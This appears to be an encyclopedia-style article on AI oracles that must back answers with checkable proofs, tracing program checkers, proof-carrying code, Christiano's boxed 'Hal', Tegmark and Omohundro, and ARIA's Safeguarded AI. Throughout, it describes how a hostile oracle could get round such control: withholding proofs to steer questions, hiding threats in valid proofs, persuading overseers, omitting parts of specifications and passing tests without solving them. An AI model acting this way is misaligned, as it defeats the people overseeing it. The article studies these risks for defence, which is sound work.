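# Oracles that must supply checkable proofs or certificates with their answers

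## What it means to accept an answer only with a proof

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name. The *Oracle AI* reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion, describes the oracle as superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human expert. One proposal for using such a system without trusting it is to accept an answer only when it comes with evidence that people or a simple program can check, and to reject any other answer, however plausible it sounds. The evidence can be a formal proof, a certificate, or a computation or experiment that others can repeat.

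Confining a powerful AI system to answering questions looks safer than letting it run laboratories or bank accounts. In *Thinking inside the box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom cautiously conclude that an oracle is probably safer than an AI system free to act, though they still find considerable difficulties. People act on an oracle's answers, so an answer can have much the same effect as an action, as when an engineer builds what the oracle designed.

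An oracle may be wrong. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, produce false statements as fluently as true ones. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) thinks such errors matter little when a model writes formal proofs, because the program that checks them will reject any invalid proof and make the model try again.

An oracle may also have aims of its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued informally that every oracle would. Very few of the things a system could believe about a question are correct, so a system that reliably arrives at the correct ones must contain some process that selects for them, and such a process in effect has a goal. More computing power would serve that goal, and a capable enough oracle might seize it at everyone else's expense. The step from selecting correct beliefs to wanting resources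 is quick, and not everyone accepts it. Luke Muehlhauser's taxonomy of oracles allows for systems that calculate outputs from inputs without wanting anything.

Asking for evidence makes this dispute less pressing. To make a goal-driven oracle safe by fixing its goals would, according to LessWrong, take a full specification of human values, and anyone who had one could build a safe AI system outright and skip the oracle. Checking evidence takes much less. A false answer fails the check whether the system blundered or lied, and nobody has to find out which. (True answers that do harm are a separate problem, and checking does not solve it.)

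### The arrangement

An answer passes through four steps.

1. People state a question, together with a specification: the formal statement of what an answer must satisfy.
2. The prover, which is the untrusted AI system, searches for an answer and returns it with evidence.
3. The checker, a simple deterministic program, tests the evidence against the specification and accepts or rejects it.
4. A rule for release fixes what leaves the system after the check, and people use only that.

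Designs differ most in what they release after checking the proof. Kleppmann has programmers in mind, who want both the software and the proof that it meets its specification. In *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, an essay on getting useful work out of an AI system whose aims conflict with ours, the checker outputs a single bit, which records whether it received a correct proof, and discards the proof. In Paul Christiano's 2010 post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, the filter also accepts messages from the prover for a fixed period, such as ten minutes, and always reports at the end of it, so the timing of the reply carries no information. The last two designs are strict because a valid proof can also encode other content, such as a threat or a trick aimed at whoever reads it.

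### The number 8051

Requiring a proof with each answer relies on answers being easier to check than to find. Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls a school mathematics contest of about 1960 that gave him five minutes to factor 8051 without a calculator. He was sure he could try every possible divisor up to about 90, the square root of 8051, in that time. But he spent a couple of minutes looking for a trick, went back to dividing too late and missed the problem. The trick was to write 8051 as 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Someone who instead tries the prime numbers in order will fail 22 times before reaching 83.

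Checking the answer takes one multiplication: 83 × 97 = 8300 − 249 = 8051. The result is the same whether the factors came from a clever student, a lucky guess or a machine trying to deceive the reader, and the reader doesn't need to know how they were found. Pomerance observes that we can get by quite well without a theorem that a factoring method works, because anyone can easily test the factor it produces.

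The gap between finding factors and checking them becomes enormous with larger numbers. In 1984 a Cray computer at Sandia, then among the fastest machines in the world, needed 32 hours to factor 2²⁵¹ − 1. The Association for Computing Machinery put the five factors on a plaque, and a patient reader could check them with a pencil. For the product of two 1000-digit primes, according to the post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, finding the factors is practically impossible, but checking them takes a split second.

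People therefore don't have to trust the prover, but they do have to trust the question, the checker and the rule for what gets released. The number 8051 shows how each can fail. If the question is only to find two whole numbers whose product is 8051, then 1 × 8051 is correct but useless, so the question should exclude 1. A carelessly written checker that compares only the last two digits would accept 3 × 17. Under a rule that releases a single bit, people learn that 8051 has factors but not what they are. Releasing the prover's entire message gives them the factors, but also anything else the prover included.

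Kleppmann expects that as machines take over the writing of proofs, the main difficulty will be knowing whether the properties proved are the ones that mattered. He still counts this as progress, since writing a specification takes far less time than writing a proof by hand. He is surely right about the effort, but no program catches a specification that asks for the wrong thing the way a proof checker catches an error in a proof.

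### Soundness, completeness and silence

Logicians call a system of checking sound if it accepts no false statement, and complete if every true statement has evidence that it would accept. The multiplication check has both properties for claims of the form "this number is a product of two smaller ones". It is sound because no prover can supply two smaller numbers whose product is a prime such as 8053, and complete because every number that is such a product has a pair of factors that passes the check.

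Soundness protects people from the prover. Completeness guarantees less than it seems to, because it ensures only that the evidence exists, not that the prover will find it or hand it over.

A missing proof does not mean "no". Suppose people ask a prover to factor 8053 and then 8051, and it returns nothing either time. 8053 is prime, so there was nothing to find. 8051 is 83 × 97, so the prover may have run out of time, or may have found the factors and withheld them. People can't tell these cases apart just from the lack of an answer. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* treats this as a potentially fatal weakness of the approach, because a prover that withholds some proofs and supplies others could steer people's questions towards a plan of its own choosing. Running several different AI systems on the same question might expose a prover that holds back, but only if people can judge roughly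 how hard the question is.

In many formal systems, an oracle may also fail to answer because no proof exists. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system with mechanically checkable proofs and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. Even a perfect prover that always cooperated would return nothing for those statements.

To get a "no" they can rely on, people have to ask the opposite question and receive an answer with acceptable evidence. For the claim that 8053 is prime, the evidence can be the remainders it leaves when divided by each of the 24 primes up to 89, none of which is zero. A checker can repeat 24 divisions quickly, but the same list for a thousand-digit number would be impossibly long, so mathematicians have devised shorter certificates of primality. This difficulty is typical, because a single example proves that a solution exists, while proving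 that none exists means ruling out every candidate, and people know short ways to do that only for some problems.

### Three grades of evidence

What acceptance establishes depends on the kind of evidence. A formal proof is written in a language so exact that a program can check every step. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the tutorial for the proof assistant Lean (software for writing and checking formal proofs), explains that each inference and each step of a calculation must rest on earlier definitions and theorems, all the way down to the axioms. An accepted formal proof therefore establishes that the statement follows from the axioms. The statement can cover infinitely many cases, such as every whole number or every input a program might receive. Most proof assistants can also write out the full proof so that a second checker, built by other people, can verify it.

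A certificate is data that makes a particular answer quick to check, as the factors 83 and 97 do for the claim that 8051 is composite. A proposed solution to a differential equation is its own certificate, because anyone can substitute it into the equation and see whether it fits. Some methods for finding the best plan under a set of constraints also produce a certificate that no better plan exists, and *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* notes that a phone could then confirm what a powerful computer had found. Every certificate depends on a mathematical fact that connects passing the check with the truth of the claim. For factors, that fact is the meaning of multiplication, but for an optimal plan or a large prime it is a theorem that anyone using the check also relies on. Given that fact, an accepted certificate is as conclusive as a formal proof, though it usually covers only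 one case.

The remaining grade of evidence is a computation or an experiment that others can repeat, and it establishes less. If a second laboratory runs the same program on the same input and gets the same output, it has confirmed the output, but not that the program computes what its users believe it computes. The Lean tutorial makes this point about mathematical proofs that depend on a long computation, where verifying the theorem means verifying that the computation does what it should. Similarly, repeating an experiment shows only that the procedure gave the reported result again under those conditions.

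One of Christiano's examples lies on the border between certificates and experiments. He imagines asking a prover for a physical theory that accounts for a large body of unexplained data. A program can check the theory against every recorded measurement as strictly as it can check a multiplication, but the next measurement may still disagree. The check is therefore sound for the claim that the theory fits these data, but not for the claim people care about, that the theory is true. More experiments make a false theory less likely to survive, but no number of them can prove a theory true.

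### A proof in Lean

Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and a non-profit organisation, the Lean FRO, has steered its development since 2023. The claim about 8051 takes three short lines in it:

```
theorem factors_8051 :
    83 * 97 = 8051 :=
  rfl
```

The word `theorem` announces a statement with a proof, and `factors_8051` is a name of the writer's choosing. The colon introduces the statement, `83 * 97 = 8051`, in which the asterisk stands for multiplication, and the sign `:=` separates the statement from its proof. The proof is the single word `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself. It suffices because Lean reduces 83 * 97 to 8051 by calculation, which leaves 8051 = 8051. The Lean tutorial proves 2 + 3 = 5 the same way. If the prover had written 83 * 96 instead, the statement would still have been legitimate, but Lean would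 have reduced the left side to 7968 and rejected the proof. A legitimate statement in Lean can therefore be false. *Notes on Lean* makes the same point with 0 = 0 and 1 = 0, which are both legitimate statements, though only the first has a proof.

This theorem already contains the answer, so people could not have written it before they knew the factors. A version that works as a question looks like this:

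```
theorem splits_8051 :
    ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8051 :=
  ⟨83, 97, by decide, by decide, rfl⟩
```

The sign `∃` means "there exist", `Nat` is Lean's name for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and `∧` means "and". The second line claims that there are natural numbers a and b, both greater than 1, whose product is 8051. In Lean, you can prove that something exists by naming it and showing that it has the required property. The last line gives 83 and 97, then a proof of each of the three conditions in turn; `by decide` has Lean settle 1 < 83 and 1 < 97 by calculation. People write the first two lines, including the condition that rules out 1 × 8051, and the prover supplies only the third. If the prover could also edit the second line, it could prove something easier and the checker would accept it.

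The kernel, the small part of Lean that makes the final check, handles far larger proofs in the same way as the one about 8051. For example, according to the Lean FRO's chronicle, the AI company Anthropic announced in September 2026 a Lean formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2.

According to Lean's website, this kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". The guarantee is that the statement follows from the axioms, and a user can add axioms. In a two-line example from the Lean tutorial, an axiom declares that a false proposition has a proof, and Lean then accepts a proof that 1 = 0. Lean's check is correct, because anything follows from a contradiction. A release rule that requires only Lean's acceptance would let that proof through, so the rule must also specify which axioms a prover may use.

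## How the proposal developed

Computer scientists worked out how to accept answers from an untrusted source well before anyone considered AI systems as the source. They were concerned first with faulty programs and later with code from strangers.

### Programs that check their work

Proving a program correct for every possible input is hard, and testing it on some inputs gives no guarantee about the others. In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1989) proposed judging each output as it appears. Their program checker takes a program, one input and the program's output for that input, and decides whether the output is right. Researchers who later won a grant to develop the method called it a healthy compromise between proof and testing, because a checker is only as hard to design as an algorithm for the problem (Grantome).

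Blum and Kannan (1995) published the journal version under the same title. It contains checkers for sorting, for the rank of a matrix and for the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. Suppose a program outputs 97 as the greatest common divisor of 8051 and 8633. Two divisions confirm that 97 divides both, but a larger common divisor might still exist. If the program also outputs the equation 14 × 8633 − 15 × 8051 = 97, the user can rule that out, because any number that divides both 8051 and 8633 must divide the left side, and therefore 97, so it can't be larger than 97.

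Many programs return only "yes" or "no", and a checker can test such an answer by querying the program again. Suppose a program that reports whether a number has a divisor in a given range answers "yes" for 8051 and the range from 2 to 89. The checker queries the lower half of the range, uses the answer to pick the half that should contain a divisor, and repeats. After seven queries only 83 is left, and one division confirms that it divides 8051. If the original "yes" had been wrong, the search would have ended at a number that doesn't divide 8051.

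A "no" is harder to check, and here the checkers often choose their questions at random. The checker almost certainly accepts if the program is right on every input, and almost certainly rejects if the output in question is wrong. More rounds make a mistake as unlikely as the user wishes. If the program is right on this input but wrong on others, the checker may accept or reject. According to a second grant description at Grantome, formal verification covers all inputs before the program runs, whereas a checker gives a probabilistic guarantee about the input at hand.

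Blum and Kannan's aim was reliability. Their definition treats the program as a fixed function, which gives the same reply to the same question whatever the checker asked before. A buggy program behaves like that. A prover that remembers the earlier questions and adapts its lies to them need not, and some of the randomised checkers offer no guarantee against it. (The division by 83 would still catch it.)

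### Code that carries its proof

George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to make it safe to run code from strangers. Operating systems let users load small programs into the system's core, where they run fast but where one bad instruction can corrupt the whole machine. (This core is also called a kernel, but it is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) A typical example is a packet filter, which looks at each packet of data arriving from the network and decides whether an application should receive it. Operating systems guarded against unsafe filters by interpreting them in a restricted language, adding checks around their use of memory, or requiring a programming language with built-in safety, all of which slowed the filters down.

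*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) described proof-carrying code, a method that checks the safety of kernel extensions when they are loaded instead of while they run.

1. The receiving machine publishes a safety policy, which lists what the code may do and the logical rules that a proof may use.
2. The code producer writes the program in machine code, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends the program and the proof together.
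3. The receiving machine reads the program and works out the exact statement that must be true for it to be safe.
4. A small checker tests whether the enclosed proof establishes that statement. If it does, the machine installs the program and runs it with no further checks.

The receiving machine derives the statement to be proved from the code, so a producer can't substitute a valid proof of something else. If someone alters the program in transit, the statement changes with it, and either the old proof no longer fits or the altered program is still safe. The machine needs no signature and doesn't need to know who wrote the code.

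The short policy in these first experiments let a filter read only the packet and a small scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. The filter also had to leave certain registers alone and could jump only forwards, which guarantees that it finishes. Necula and Lee wrote several filters by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor. The proofs had to be checked only once, which took between 1 and 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than equivalents built with any of the older protections. Necula's 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code* applied the method to assembly-language extensions of programs written in ML, a language that strictly tracks data types, and required the code to respect those types.

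The packet-filter policy protects the machine but doesn't require a filter to choose the right packets, so a filter that discards every packet would pass. Users need some other assurance that a filter chooses correctly.

### From strangers' code to a hostile AI

Christiano applied the same rule to AI systems that might be hostile. Christiano (2010), *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, describes an AI called Hal that can improve itself. Its makers can't show that it is "friendly", the forum's word for an AI system that wants what is good for people. They ask Hal to design a friendly AI system and to supply whatever an automatic test needs to confirm that the design is friendly. Hal runs under encryption, so outsiders can learn nothing from its computations, and its output is released only if it passes the test. Christiano noted that the arrangement would also work for other problems with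 a single answer that a program can verify.

Necula and Lee did not need such secrecy because a machine checked their packet filters, and a machine can't be manipulated the way a person reading a superintelligent system's message perhaps can. One commenter suggested that the AI write a textbook on how to build a friendly system, so that people could understand the theory and do the work themselves. Christiano would have been very afraid to give the AI such a powerful channel, even if several generations of researchers rewrote the book in turn.

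Christiano considered the test the weak point, and so did his critics. The first commenter thought it very unlikely that people could build a hostile superintelligence and verify a finished mind it handed them, yet be unable to build a friendly superintelligence directly. The proof techniques the commenter was working on were meant to preserve trusted programmers' good intentions while a system modified itself, and couldn't supply good intentions that were missing at the start. Christiano answered that the commenter underestimated how much a superintelligence could help by writing the proof. He thought people would need a formal language for defining friendliness, and admitted that finding one might be as hard as the original problem.

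Another commenter proposed giving the system only those parts of the problem for which a secure proof procedure exists. Much of the later discussion followed this narrower approach. Christiano's follow-up of 20 December 2010, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, includes the filter and the request for a physical theory. Yudkowsky later described an extreme case, an oracle that reports only whether it has found a proof of a given statement in standard set theory.

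In 2012 Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed ways to control an oracle. Most of these methods act on the oracle itself, by confining it, limiting what it knows or shaping its goals, and they found weaknesses throughout. They also worried that the oracle might persuade the people in charge of it to do what it wanted. Checking answers plays a smaller part in the survey. They considered a general oracle, and many questions people would like to ask it, such as how to end a war, have no answer that anyone can test before acting on it.

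Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on the limits of AI safety, examined the verifiers of proofs in *What are the ultimate limits to computational techniques* (2017). The paper classifies them, and its categories include people, programs, communities of mathematicians and superintelligent systems. Any verifier may be faulty, so a second has to check it, then a third has to check the second, and the regress ends only where people agree to trust something unproved. He concludes that nobody can be completely certain about a proof, or about a program or AI system whose safety depends on one.

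Every verifier must itself be verified, but some are easier to verify than others. Many people can read a program of a few hundred lines, and others can write a second version and compare the results. Nobody can check the judgement of a superintelligent system in these ways, or that of a committee it has been talking to.

### Whether a proof can bind a much smarter prover

The boldest version of the idea comes from the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they seek protection from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities in every area, even when the AGI is hostile or controlled by malicious people.

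1. An AGI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions.
2. People can have every dangerous machine refuse to act without a formal proof that the action meets a specification.
3. No system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood.
4. A simple, reliable machine can check a proof cheaply. The checker for Metamath, one of the older proof languages, takes about 300 lines in the programming language Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.
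5. People can therefore rely on the proof whatever the system that wrote it wants.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, and the prime number 8053 shows why that step is plausible. Even a superintelligence can't find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8053, so greater intelligence is no advantage at this step.

Intelligence can still be a great advantage outside the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro let AI write the code and the proof but never the checker. People write the specification, with help from AGI to make sure it covers everything. That help is a problem because an untrustworthy AGI that can't forge a proof may still suggest leaving something out of the specification.

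Hardware tampering can also get around a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which someone hides a tiny capacitor in a computer chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor until it opens a back door. A proof about the chip's design would still be valid, because the design contains no such capacitor. They call for devices that detect tampering and for mathematics that bounds the difference between a physical machine and its formal model. Their claim that it is "provably physically impossible" for a system to break its specification depends on such work, much of which they list as unsolved.

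They also argue that safety requires proof, based on Gödel's completeness theorem, which is a different result from his theorem about unprovable truths. The completeness theorem guarantees a proof for any statement that holds in every situation the axioms allow. If a safety property has no proof, then some situation the axioms allow must violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AGI may find and exploit that situation.

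This works when the axioms completely describe a computer with finitely many states. It works less well for a machine in the physical world, because the axioms may omit a physical law and so allow a situation that cannot occur. A proof may then be missing even though there is no real danger. The theorem also sets no limit on the length of a proof. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and a proof that checked them one at a time would exist in principle, but no computer could finish it.

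Christiano put a filter between one system and its readers, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro want proof requirements at every stage of a possible disaster. Under their plan, if a terrorist group tried to use AGI to design and release a virus, the design software would reject designs without a proof of safety for humans, the DNA synthesis machines would not run, the drones would not fly, and the computer chips would not execute uncertified AI programs. The first of these safeguards is a problem because nobody has a formal definition of a molecule that is safe for humans. Tegmark and Omohundro recognize that large specifications are hard and suggest starting with easy ones, such as the requirement that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials.

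In "Provably Safe Systems" (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro extend proof-carrying code to hardware, contracts and artificial general intelligence itself. They credit the idea to Necula's 1998 thesis, though the first paper on it appeared in 1996. They consider neural networks, the kind of trained system behind today's AI, too messy to verify, so they expect most of the software allowed to run to be ordinary programs. Networks would discover the methods, and AI would then rewrite them as programs with proofs. They call this expectation controversial. They also predicted that automated theorem proving was about to take off, and that forecast has held up well, as the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows.

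### A government programme changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a related plan, the Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple with a budget of £59 million. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, the original aim was to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should affect the world only through a "gatekeeper", a procedure that verifies what the AI proposes. Like earlier proposals, the plan sought a safe way to use dangerous AI, and it has much in common with "guaranteed safe AI", a framework Dalrymple and others published in May 2024.

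The programme had three parts: tools for writing and checking formal models, machine-learning research to train AI systems to use those tools, and applications. One application team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply and built mathematical models of how it works.

ARIA dropped the machine-learning part first. In its interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial development would soon supply most of the abilities the programme had meant to pay for. Shortly before the application deadline, he told colleagues he would probably select no team. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop, and they did. The £18 million set aside for that work went to the tools.

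In early 2026 ARIA dropped the next round of projects on the programme's original applications, physical systems such as energy grids, and turned to cybersecurity. The programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, explains that progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available". Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The gatekeeper depended on high-risk AI not being openly available, because an attacker who can rent an equally capable model elsewhere will not submit to a proof requirement.

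Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, took over as director, and Dalrymple became its technical adviser. Her revised thesis shifts the aim from safety towards security. Its goal is resilience, meaning that society's important systems can withstand attacks and failures, including those that AI makes worse. Dalrymple's leading example was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use. The precedent was an American military research programme in which formally verified software, including an operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by hired testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. Verifying that software took people enormous effort, and ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of the work.

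Dalrymple also thought the tools could help train AI. A model that learns to write programs by passing tests can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. A proof has to cover every case, so cheating is much harder.

In the summer of 2026 the agency invited teams either to build and verify security-critical components or to attack them. By September the build-and-verify track was taking applications on a rolling basis, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

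In her list of open questions, Ammann is less confident than Tegmark and Omohundro about an untrusted prover. The programme assumes that AI agents can help with formal methods without being trusted blindly, but she writes that their usefulness still depends on how reliable and well-intentioned they are. The five-step argument allows for this, since a hostile system can still withhold good proofs. Ammann shares Kleppmann's concern about specifications, and part of the programme now develops ways for people to examine specifications and their underlying assumptions.

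### Proof-carrying output

In May 2026, three researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and one at Google extended proof-carrying code from programs to the answers that AI systems give. Their paper, *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), calls the framework proof-carrying output. Despite the title, its main aim is accountability, so that someone who acts on an AI system's answer can show afterwards that the answer followed the rules.

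An authority such as a tax office publishes a rule φ that a program can always evaluate. The rule takes a signed input x and an AI system's output y, and the pair complies if φ(x, y) = 1. The AI system returns y with a proof of compliance, which independent software validates. Before acting, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the question, the specification, the answer, the proof, the version of the validating software and the time, on a ledger that people can add to but not delete from. The commitment fixes its contents without revealing them. The user discloses the proof only if an auditor asks, and nobody can later swap in a different answer or backdate the check.

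Avni and colleagues built working versions for calculating tax, checking that a self-driving vehicle complies with its rules, and making recommendations transparent. They used Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and a logic for statements about signals that change over time. To make proofs easier to obtain, they suggest that regulators publish small language models trained on standard cases and their proofs.

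Avni and colleagues' main contribution is a record of what was checked, by which version and when, which the older proposals lack. The user keeps the proof as evidence for an auditor, whereas the strictest filters discard it. The framework does not cover free prose, the truth of the inputs or the correctness of the specification. If a taxpayer signs a false statement of income, the system can return the wrong tax with a valid proof.

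## Which questions have short certificates in principle

A composite number is a product of smaller whole numbers, and those factors certify that it is composite. For example, 8051 is 83 × 97. In complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, a family of yes-or-no questions such as "is this number composite?" belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate that is short and quick to check.

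Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, states the definition in terms of a test R(w, y), where w is the input to the question and y is a proposed certificate. The family is in NP if both of these conditions hold:

- A program can carry out the test in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.
- The answer for w is "yes" exactly when some y passes the test, and y need be no longer than a fixed power of the length of w.

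For composite numbers, w is the number, y is a proposed divisor, and the test is whether y lies strictly between 1 and w and divides w. Length is measured in digits, so a thousand-digit composite number has a certificate of at most a thousand digits, although finding one by trying every possible divisor might take 10⁵⁰⁰ divisions. The words "exactly when" require the test to be both sound and complete.

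Many practical questions have this form. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, list several, among them whether a salesperson can visit every town on a list and return home within a given distance. The certificate is the route. Another is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables of a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Cook's example has four variables:

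(P or Q or R) and (not P or Q or not R) and (P or not Q or S) and (not P or not R or not S)

The certificate "P and Q true, R and S false" passes, which a reader can confirm by checking one bracket at a time. Cook proved in 1971 that for any question in NP, a program can quickly write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the answer is "yes". Questions in NP that can stand in for every other question in NP in this way are called NP-complete.

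### Why "no" may have no short certificate

If no choice of values satisfies a formula with 100 variables, showing that one choice fails doesn't rule out the others, and there are about 10³⁰ of them. Similarly, in the travelling salesperson problem, one route is enough to prove that a tour under 1,000 kilometres exists, but a claim that no tour is that short covers every possible tour, and there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ of them for 20 towns.

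The class coNP contains the questions whose "no" answers have short certificates. For example, a single satisfying assignment proves that the answer to "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" is "no". No known type of certificate for the answer "yes" is always short, and most complexity theorists expect that none exists, which is equivalent to the conjecture that NP and coNP are different classes.

According to Cook, the conjecture is equivalent to the claim that, in any formal system for proving formulas unsatisfiable whose proofs a program can check quickly, the shortest proofs of some formulas grow faster than any fixed power of the formula's length. A more intelligent prover could not get around this, because the proofs themselves would be too long. The conjecture concerns only the worst cases, so most formulas that people care about could still have short proofs. Interactive proofs, in which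 the verifier asks the prover random questions, can avoid the limit by accepting a tiny chance of error.

Some questions have short certificates for both "yes" and "no" answers. Cook's example is whether a number has a divisor below a given bound. To show that 8051 has no divisor from 2 to 82, the prover can supply the complete factorisation 83 × 97. Every divisor of 8051 above 1 is a product of some of these primes, so the smallest is 83. The same method works for a thousand-digit number if the checker can confirm that the factors are prime.

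### Certificates for primes

In 1975 the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt proved that every prime number has a short certificate of primality, even though the claim that a number has no divisors except 1 and itself doesn't seem to have one. The certificate for 8053 consists of the number 2 and the factorisation of the number just below it, 8052 = 2² × 3 × 11 × 61. The checker calculates the remainder when 2 to the power 8052 is divided by 8053, then repeats the calculation with the exponent 8052 divided by each of the four primes in turn.

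| Power of 2 | Exponent | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁸⁰⁵² | 8052 | 1 |
| 2⁴⁰²⁶ | 8052 ÷ 2 | 8052 |
| 2²⁶⁸⁴ | 8052 ÷ 3 | 3497 |
| 2⁷³² | 8052 ÷ 11 | 2180 |
| 2¹³² | 8052 ÷ 61 | 6694 |

The remainders of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on eventually repeat in a cycle. Because the remainder in the top row is 1, the length of the cycle divides 8052. If the cycle were shorter than 8052, its length would also divide one of the other four exponents, and the remainder in that row would be 1 too. None of those remainders is 1, so the cycle has 8052 different remainders, which must be all the numbers from 1 to 8052.

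Suppose 8053 had a divisor d between 1 and itself. Then d would appear somewhere in the cycle, and multiplying it by some power of 2 would leave a remainder of 1. But every multiple of d leaves a remainder that d divides, and d doesn't divide 1. So 8053 is prime.

The checker can compute 2⁸⁰⁵² in about twenty multiplications by repeated squaring. It must also verify that 3, 11 and 61 are prime, so the full certificate contains a smaller certificate for each, built the same way. The full certificate for a thousand-digit prime lists at most a few thousand primes. The prover's job is harder because it must factor the number one less than the prime.

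Since 2002, a program has been able to decide whether a number is prime in polynomial time without a certificate. *NP and Computational Intractability* (Wayne, 2005) gives the step count as the eighth power of the number's length, or 10²⁴ steps for a thousand-digit number. A certificate can save a great deal of work even when a checker could, in principle, settle the question alone.

### Certificates that nothing better exists

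To claim that a plan is the best available is to claim that no better one exists. Suppose a workshop makes x units of one product and y of another, and earns 3 on each unit of the first and 2 on each unit of the second. It can make at most 4 units in total and at most 2 of the first product. The best plan maximises 3x + 2y subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 2, and x, y ≥ 0.

Making 2 units of each earns 10. To prove that no plan earns more, the prover supplies two multipliers, 2 for the limit on the total and 1 for the limit on the first product. The checker then does the following sum:

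1. Twice the limit x + y ≤ 4 is 2x + 2y ≤ 8.
2. Once the limit x ≤ 2 is x ≤ 2.
3. Added together, they give 3x + 2y ≤ 10.

Every permitted plan obeys both limits, so it earns at most 10. There are infinitely many plans, since the workshop may make fractions of a unit, but two multipliers are enough to prove this bound for all of them. The checker must confirm that neither multiplier is negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. The multipliers 3 and 0 would also pass, and would prove 3x + 3y ≤ 12. It follows that no plan can earn more than 12, which is true but too weak to show that 10 is the maximum.

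The prover can always find multipliers that close the gap when the quantities may be fractions and the limits and earnings are sums like these. This is the duality theorem of linear programming. Multipliers can also prove that no plan meets the limits. If the limits are x + y ≤ 4, x ≥ 3 and y ≥ 2, adding the last two gives x + y ≥ 5, which contradicts the first.

The guarantee disappears when the quantities must be whole numbers. Suppose a table takes 2 hours to make and earns 5, and the workshop has 3 hours. If x is the number of tables, the best whole-number plan is x = 1, which earns 5, but multiplying the limit 2x ≤ 3 by 2.5 proves only that 5x ≤ 7.5. To prove that 5 is the maximum, the prover has to split the problem into cases. Either x is at most 1, which gives 5x ≤ 5, or x is at least 2, which breaks the limit. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of products,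 and Arora and Barak include whole-number planning of this kind among the NP-complete problems.

### Traces from satisfiability solvers

Engineers use SAT solvers, programs that search for values that satisfy a formula, to look for faults in chip designs and software. A satisfying choice usually means a fault, and an unsatisfiable formula means the design has no fault of the kind sought. A bug in the solver may make it report "unsatisfiable" wrongly, so modern solvers can also write a trace of their reasoning for a separate program to check.

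A two-line trace can show that the constraints "P or Q", "P or not Q", "not P or Q", and "not P or not Q" cannot all be true.

1. P is true. The checker supposes that P is false. Then "P or Q" makes Q true and "P or not Q" makes Q false, which is impossible, so the line is correct.
2. Contradiction. With P true, "not P or Q" makes Q true and "not P or not Q" makes it false.

Each line of the trace is a new constraint, and the checker uses the same simple routine to confirm that it follows from the earlier ones. A good line rules out a vast number of choices at once, so a trace can be much shorter than a list of all the choices. Researchers have written checkers for these traces and proved the checkers correct in proof assistants.

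The method runs into the limit that the conjecture predicts. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that traces built only from steps like these must grow exponentially for formulas that assert that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no sharing. A child can see that this is impossible. Trace formats that also let the solver introduce new variables have short refutations of the same formulas, so much depends on the kind of reasoning that the checker accepts. (The largest traces people have produced fill many terabytes.)

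### True statements with no proof

All the questions above have some proof, even if it is only a list of every case. Questions about whether a program ever finishes may have none. If the program finishes, a record of its run is a certificate. Cook describes this kind of question as the counterpart of NP with no limit on the certificate's length. If the program runs forever, there is no complete record to check, so a proof has to be a mathematical argument.

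Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it finishes. So no sound proof system can prove every true claim of the form "this program runs forever". If one could, a program could decide whether any given program finishes by running it while searching through all possible proofs, until either the given program stops or the search finds a proof that it runs forever.

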